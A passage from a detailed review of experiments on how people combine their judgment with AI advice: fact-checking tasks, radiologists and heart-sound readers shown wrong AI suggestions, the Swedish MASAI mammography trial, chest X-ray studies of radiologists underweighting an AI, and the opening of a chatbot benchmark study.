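Later work supports the idea that AI advice reduces effort, but suggests that the advice often improves accuracy more than the reduced effort lowers it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability, and could search the web. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds. On average, seeing the estimates reduced effort by roughly a tenth, yet accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%.

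Agarwal and colleagues also made the advice less precise by reducing the AI's estimates to three possible values. If precise advice made people pay less attention, this should have raised their accuracy, but it was 72.5%, about the same as with the full estimates. The experiment, which had about 2,000 participants, varied how much of one AI's information people saw, so it tests the same trade-off without directly comparing a better AI with a worse one.

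Agarwal and colleagues' data also show why the trade-off came out differently from Dell'Acqua's model. In the model, a person who makes the effort is always right, so the team performs best where the AI is least sure. In the data, participants worked hardest when the AI gave even odds, but they were right only 62% of the time in those cases. Effort achieved less than the model assumes, so an AI that discouraged it did less damage.

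Another experiment varied the AI's accuracy. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had 545 people read transcripts of an old television game show and guess which of three contestants was telling the truth. The participants then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They improved on their own guesses with an AI that was 60% accurate, but not with one that was 40% accurate. With a 20% accurate AI, they did worse than on their own unless they knew how inaccurate it was. The better AI made the better team here, but people made their own guesses before seeing the AI's, so the AI couldn't have reduced the effort they put into those guesses. The groups also read different transcripts, which makes their scores hard to compare.

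People have the least incentive to check an AI that is rarely wrong, but none of these experiments used one that erred only once in a hundred cases. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep reviewers attentive. But Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying for accuracy becomes ever more expensive as the AI improves, extending a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon.

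A reviewer's effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. Suppose her chance of catching an error equals her effort *e*, the effort costs her *e*²/2, and she gets a bonus for every correct output. She then chooses an effort equal to the bonus multiplied by the AI's error rate. To get her to catch half the errors, the firm has to pay a bonus of 3.3 units per correct output if the AI is 85% accurate, and 50 units if it is 99% accurate. More elaborate payment rules may slow this rise, but Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on measured accuracy, the payment grows without limit as errors become rare.

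Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors among the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer for catching those. If 5% of the outputs are planted errors and she earns 10 units for each one she corrects, she again chooses to catch half of all errors, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost the firm an average of 0.25 units per output. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones, so they suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

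## Doctors given wrong suggestions when reading mammograms and heart sounds

A good AI makes too few mistakes for researchers to learn quickly how doctors handle them, so medical researchers often plant errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest employers do. Some make up wrong suggestions, and others select cases that a real AI got wrong. Either method lets them measure how often a professional catches errors with a few dozen cases, but the AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than one in a clinic would be.

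### Made-up suggestions for mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying what a mammogram shows. Doctors use the category to decide on the patient's next steps. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced it, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

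| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate. Experience hardly affected how often radiologists were right when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced group corrected more than twice as many errors as the least experienced. For the 40 images, the formula for team accuracy gives roughly 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said it was surprising that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists.

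Diagnostic Imaging reported that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without the system. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions, the harm from wrong ones and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Later studies with other designs have found smaller effects. In one from Milan, summarised in 2026 by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

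A doctor can also read an image correctly despite a wrong AI suggestion, then follow that suggestion when planning the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 simulation in which radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's care plan to match the AI's estimate. Scoring only the categories would have missed these errors.

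### Cancers that a real AI missed

Dratsch's group planned to use eye tracking to see how radiologists reach decisions with AI. A group at the University of Nottingham has since done so, using a commercial AI's real mistakes and comparing AI-aided reading with unaided reading. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes the study, and the full paper came out in *Radiology* in July 2026.

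Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, an AI that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers set Lunit to display every region that scored 10 or more. They had deliberately included many mammograms that Lunit got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

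On the 14 missed cancers, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Harder cases can't explain the drop, because the readers had already read the same images without the AI.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that radiologists handled false alarms well, but they still recalled about six in ten of these women. It is odd that incorrect marks improved their readings, and an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in a normal mammogram when they read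 it alone, but only two did after the AI had put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Readers may have taken such low scores as reassurance.

Greater reluctance to recall women in the second round could also explain both results, since readers would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the AI displayed. All ten read without the AI first, so the design can't fully separate the AI's effect from the effect of the order.

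The eye-tracking measures changed much less than sensitivity did. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixations were also slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but the abstract reports this for the false alarms and AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Changes this small seem unlikely to account for the loss of four or five cancers out of 14, although in Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), a breast radiologist writes that the eye tracking "explained the mechanism". Readers may have looked at the cancers about as much as before and judged them differently because the AI hadn't marked them.

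Looking at less of a mammogram can also be a sign that the AI is helping. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1% and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the region with the lesion. Their overall accuracy improved, although RSNA noted no clear change in mean sensitivity or specificity. Concentrating on what the AI marks saves a radiologist effort when the marks are right, but she can miss a cancer when they are wrong.

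### Heart sounds and an AI that stops working

An AI may also suddenly start making errors, for example after a software update or an equipment fault. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents.

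According to the instructions, the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that they were right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

As the AI's accuracy fell, the participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and these initial answers didn't become significantly less accurate. These participants had identified many of the sounds correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so 58% is also the catch rate there.

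Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. The early decline was probably hard to detect. Suppose a physician working alone is right on three recordings in four, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. On average, she would disagree with the AI on three recordings in ten when it is 90% accurate, and on four or five in ten when it is 60% accurate. She could easily attribute the extra disagreements to chance or to her own mistakes. In the last block, however, she would disagree with it on seven or eight in ten.

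Many participants seem to have doubted themselves instead of the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial judgments, although these stayed about as accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's stated accuracy of 96% may have led participants to overestimate the system.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The team should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the team did worse. In the other three blocks, the team did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants. It therefore never reached complementarity, which means doing better than both the AI alone and the person alone.

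The more accurate AI produced the more accurate team here. But everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or habit may have contributed to the decline. The last block is also hard to interpret because the mismatched displays could have confused people as well as warned them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having people judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick decisions to make people think a case through. Pesapane advises radiology trainees to judge first and calls it the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged first were no more accurate overall, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so a gap of this size in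 one block could be due to chance. Still, the trial doesn't support the idea that judging first helps people resist a failing AI.

An earlier experiment had been more encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

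Some participants saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and some of these were also told how confident the AI was when its confidence was low. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group worked without AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanations shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
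|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the rate at which people caught the AI's errors, although people without AI did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with forcing designs also made worse use of the AI's good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people with forcing designs were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people with explanations.

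Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy in either experiment, but the results differed on whether it helped people catch errors. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Buçinca and colleagues' AI made errors by failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who had already spotted the potatoes on the plate could see that they were missing from the list. The AI for heart sounds gave only a label of normal or abnormal, so participants who disagreed with it had no reasoning to check. They had also read that it was 96% accurate.

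Buçinca and colleagues also found that people liked and trusted the AI less when they did better on the meals it got wrong. Forcing helped everyone choose the ingredient to remove, but on the whole task, which included choosing a substitute, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on those meals. If a hospital adopted such a design, the staff it protected might therefore like it least, and it might be least useful to those who most needed help.

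RSNA's release on the mammography experiment suggested other safeguards, including showing how confident the AI is. But in Buçinca and colleagues' data, people who saw the AI's confidence did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Developers are still pursuing the idea. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system, presented at RSNA's 2026 conference, that indicates how reliable its own reading is. Its sensitivity was 93%, but sensitivity doesn't measure how many of the system's errors a radiologist would catch.

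### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors measure the catch rate, which is only one term in the formula for team accuracy. Another is the AI's error rate, which the experimenter sets by planting the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against generalising Dratsch and colleagues' figures to clinical practice, partly for this reason and partly because the AI system was simulated.

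The Nottingham figures show how much the AI's error rate matters. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, or 35%. If readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on those 14, they need to gain 17 points on the other 26 to find as many cancers as before. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers and readers lost the same 32 points on them, a gain of 3.6 points on the rest would be enough.

In ordinary screening, most women don't have cancer, so an AI misses few cancers in absolute terms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies, estimated that AI false negatives made up between 0.02% and 0.12% of 447,676 examinations, depending on how high a score counted as suspicious. They made up 23% of the Nottingham test set. At the 0.12% rate, the AI would miss 12 cancers in 10,000 examinations, and a reader whose sensitivity fell by 32 percentage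 points would overlook about four more of those 12.

Four is only a rough guide because, as in Dell'Acqua's model, readers may check less when an AI is rarely wrong. The Nottingham readers had little experience with AI. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, which warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change after a software update if they are used to the AI performing well. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

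A single study can measure both the errors an AI passes on and its net effect if people judge each case with and without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts did this when estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice also led them to overturn correct independent judgments, at an automation bias rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make them more severe.

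### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme, measured the net effect on patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew who was in which group, but the radiologists did. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026.

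Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how radiologists used an AI system called Transpara. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations that scored 8 to 10, to avoid distracting radiologists with too many marks. Radiologists read these images first without the marks and then with them. This resembles cognitive forcing, except that they could see the risk score from the start. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

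The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. If radiologists relied too much on low risk scores, some of the cancers they overlooked should appear here. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results:

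| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% because the AI would save work, so the result meets their standard but does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or more advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only as descriptive.

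The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant. Together with the interval cancer rates, it implies that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is a net gain of 14 per 10,000 women, which allows for any cancers that radiologists overlooked because of the AI. Radiologists in Sweden may well have made the errors that Taib and colleagues studied, but the AI's help outweighed them.

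Most of the rise in sensitivity came from these extra detections, because the interval cancer rate fell by only about two per 10,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and Lång and colleagues name such overdiagnosis as a possible side effect. In their analysis of the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. In the final results, however, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

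Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings and the standard group 83,231, a reduction of 44.3%. The reduction in reading time may be somewhat smaller, because readers in the Nottingham study took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none.

Results from two routine screening programmes show the same pattern, although neither programme randomised women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was about the same. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

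MASAI's gain may have come as much from how the AI divided the work as from its advice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes AI that sorts examinations from AI that helps a radiologist read them, and MASAI used both. Sorting assigned the second reader to the examinations most likely to show cancer. Radiologists also knew which list held more cancers, which may have made them more willing to recall women from it. The trial compared the combination with standard screening, so it can't separate these effects. A radiologist read every examination, so there was also no AI-alone arm to show how many cancers the AI would have found by itself.

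## Radiologists who underuse a model better than most of them

Unlike the Swedish screening trial, an experiment on chest X-rays also tested the AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the radiologists' diagnoses didn't improve.

### The experiment

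The 227 radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. For each possible finding, they marked on a slider how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

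The AI, CheXpert, is an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each finding. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air makes part of the lung look cloudy, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeat readings let the researchers see how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed when she saw the AI's prediction.

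Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. The specialists read every X-ray along with the clinical history, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%.

By that standard, the AI ranked above 78% of the radiologists. The ranking uses the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. The AI's AUC was 0.85. A formula that combined its predictions with a radiologist's estimates reached 0.88, which would rank above 86% of the radiologists.

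The AI's rank depends heavily on whose judgement is used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI fell below the median radiologist, to the 43rd or 48th percentile. This standard may favour the participants, who could share the same mistakes, but the result makes it less certain that the AI is better than most radiologists than the headline figure suggests. The finding about teams is more robust. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' estimates by about 3% under the most favourable standard, and made them worse under the standards based on other participants.

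### What the AI and the clinical history added

The figures below add the estimated effects to the average for radiologists who saw only the X-ray. The first row is the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it isn't), so lower is better.

| | X-ray only | With AI | With history | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from the specialists' verdict | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.217 | 0.221 |
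| Gap from the AI's prediction | 0.212 | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.173 |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | 160 | 162 | 167 |

Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to the radiologists' accuracy. The margin of error runs from about 2% better to about 5% worse, so the experiment rules out a large average benefit. The radiologists' estimates moved almost a fifth of the way towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They also worked slightly more slowly with the AI.

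Clinical history reduced the gap by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks, which is plausible but thinly supported. The specialists had read the same histories, and that alone may explain why radiologists who saw the histories agreed with the specialists more. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases with a clear verdict, or when they corrected for radiologists who habitually state probabilities too high or too low.

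The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped on some cases and did harm on others. Seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, but less accurate and more likely to make wrong recommendations when the probability was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues report a similar split by the radiologists' own confidence. The AI helped when they had been unsure and hurt when they had been confident that nothing was there. This result needs more caution, because chance differences between readings could produce much of the pattern without any AI. A radiologist who puts a healthy patient's chance of disease at 0% can only do worse on a second reading, and one who puts it at 50% will often do better. The split by the AI's confidence doesn't have this problem, because the AI's prediction is the same whether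 or not the radiologist sees it.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's evidence is six times as likely when the condition is present, it should multiply those odds by six, giving 6 to 4, or 60%. The researchers allowed real readers to give each source too much or too little weight:

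**log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)**

The ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that she doesn't already have. To work out what she would conclude in each case, the researchers trained a separate machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from a radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions. They then compared this model's answer with what the same radiologist said after seeing the AI's prediction. This required repeat readings of the same cases, so the analysis uses 68 of the radiologists.

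The radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88) but the AI's only about a quarter (*b* = 0.26). With those weights, the reader in the example would end at 32% instead of 60%. This is automation neglect, which means giving an AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. It is the opposite of the automation bias in the mammography experiments.

But automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse. A reader who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right probability than if she hadn't moved. Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake, correlation neglect: the radiologists didn't allow for the AI having read the same image. (The paper calls this "signal dependence neglect", a broader term.)

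Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a film and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%. A colleague notices the same shadow and also says 60%. The radiologist has learned nothing new about the patient, so she should stay at 60%. If she treats her colleague's opinion as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice and becomes too sure.

Suppose the colleague says 40%, because he finds the same shadow less worrying. The radiologist should probably lower her estimate. But if only 15% of patients have pneumonia, an independent opinion of 40% would be evidence for pneumonia. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would therefore raise her estimate, from 60% to 67% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

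The radiologists' estimates showed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, but the ideal reader would have lowered her estimate. Of the models the researchers compared, only the one with both mistakes reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

The researchers didn't preregister this part of the analysis. It also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reports capture everything in her judgment that overlaps with the AI's. The researchers measured the harm from uncertain predictions directly in the experiment, but their explanation for it depends on that assumption.

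### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. A hospital might hope to identify them in advance and give the AI only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for ways to do this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), using data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Yu and colleagues combined the three to divide the radiologists into those expected to gain more and those expected to gain less, but the groups' average gains were almost the same, at 0.07 and 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. Dividing the radiologists by their actual gains produced a difference of 0.83 points. Rajpurkar's *Reporting Summary* (2024) lists careers of between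 one and 45 years, so the sample was varied enough for a fair test of experience.

Less skilled radiologists didn't reliably gain more from the AI either. A simple analysis would have suggested that they did, because anyone who reads a case badly by chance will probably read it better the next time. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and gain on another.

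These results may be compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that very experienced radiologists corrected more of the wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists caught errors, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong predictions. An experienced radiologist could catch more errors but also reject more good advice. Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced group also had only five people. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammography, AI assistance didn't significantly improve the performance of either junior or senior radiologists.

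The size of the AI's error was a better predictor. When its prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 readings, they worsened by 17 points. Radiologists can evidently neglect an AI on average and still follow some of its worst mistakes.

Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy may, however, gain more from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, for this finding. A hospital could measure how realistic that view is before giving a radiologist the AI, although Yu and colleagues suggest measuring the gain itself on a set of test cases.

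### Assigning each case to a radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist without it or a radiologist with it. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did best without its prediction, and the AI alone did worst.

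The best division of cases also depends on costs. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and estimated from the follow-up recommendations that the typical radiologist considers a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases and decide most of those without the AI. The most accurate division reduced losses from wrong decisions and saved almost half the cost of radiologists' time, compared with having them read every case unaided.

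These savings would be harder to achieve in a hospital, because the calculation is done separately for each finding. If the AI is confident that a patient's heart is normal but uncertain about the lungs, a radiologist still has to read the X-ray.

The conclusion would change if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. For these ideal readers, the best division sends many more cases to a radiologist with AI. The AI alone would still decide 21% of cases, even if a missed finding cost $10,000, because an ideal reader would only agree with it. The radiologists in the experiment had seen 50 example predictions before they started, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. The experiment didn't test longer training or months of daily use.

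With daily use, radiologists seem to reject fewer of an AI's findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They initially rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They could have overcome automation neglect. They could also have become less careful, since rejecting fewer outputs raises *k*, the share of right outputs that they don't reject, but can lower the catch rate. Patient mortality didn't change, so there is no sign of serious harm, but either explanation could still be right.

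### Predicting the best design from one experiment

An organisation can divide cases between people and an AI in too many ways to test them all. Agarwal and colleagues avoid having to test each one in their fact-checking experiment, in which members of the public judged whether statements were true. They need only one curve, *V*(*x*), the share of statements people judge correctly when shown the AI's estimate *x* of the probability that a statement is true. They call it a sufficient statistic because anyone who has it can compare ways of dividing cases without knowing why people respond as they do.

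To estimate the curve, they showed 1,501 people the AI's probability for 30 statements each. They compared people's accuracy at each probability *x* with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At *x* = 0.5, the AI is right only half the time and people did better, so people should decide. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, the AI alone did better than people who could see its estimate, so the AI should decide.

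The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of five designs and then tested all five on new participants. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No estimate for the individual statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
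| People | AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three rounded estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No estimate for the individual statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The top two rows support the radiology conclusion in a very different group of people. Once the AI decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

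The method may work less well for X-rays. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, which is usually false when their evidence overlaps with the AI's. The overlap was small in fact-checking, where people could search the web and the AI could not, but it is much larger when a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray.

People in both experiments gave the AI too little influence, the radiologists because they undervalued it and the fact-checkers because they overvalued their own judgment. Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Training people to trust an AI might therefore help radiologists but do almost nothing for fact-checkers. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside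 advice, while amateurs may trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities.

The curve can also be used to forecast how accurate teams would be with a better AI. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. If people made every decision while seeing its estimates, the forecast accuracy is 83.0%, compared with 74.1% for GPT-4o. That is 3.4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol alone, whereas the GPT-4o team was slightly more accurate than its model. The best design would leave 13.9% of the statements to people and reach 86.7%, barely more than the AI alone. The forecast assumes that people react to a given probability in the same way whichever AI it comes from, so it does not account for people becoming less careful in general as they get used to a better AI.

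### Separating the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher on the X-ray experiment, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that hospitals should give AI and radiologists separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises the editorial. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said.

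They propose three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist reads the image first and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the hospital sends some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. A hospital could switch between them. For example, the AI might read chest X-rays first overnight, and the radiologist might read first when teaching residents.

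The X-ray experiment directly supports only the third arrangement. The other two divide the work within each case, which the experiment didn't test. They might avoid both mistakes it found, because the radiologist wouldn't have to weigh the AI's reading of the image against her own. But an AI that summarised records badly could distort the clinical history, which is the information radiologists are supposed to add. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

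Their example of the third arrangement is a screening AI that clears normal images by itself and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. This goes further than the Swedish trial, in which a radiologist read every mammogram. It fits the X-ray results well, because when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, it did better alone than radiologists did with or without its help. Very few patients had predictions above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether an AI should also make positive diagnoses alone.

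## Chatbot users who score below the chatbot

A chatbot answers whatever its user types, so the user affects the AI's output as well as the final decision. An AI that reads X-rays, by contrast, gets the same image whatever the radiologist thinks. For a chatbot, *p* in the formula for team accuracy therefore depends on the user too. A chatbot that gets 90% of benchmark questions right may give the right answer in far fewer than 90% of conversations if people leave out details or ask something slightly different.

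### A benchmark turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured this loss with 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers use to compare language models. The questions covered physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics. The researchers recruited 650 people in the United States, who each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The screen did not show the chatbot's name. Participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for each right answer.

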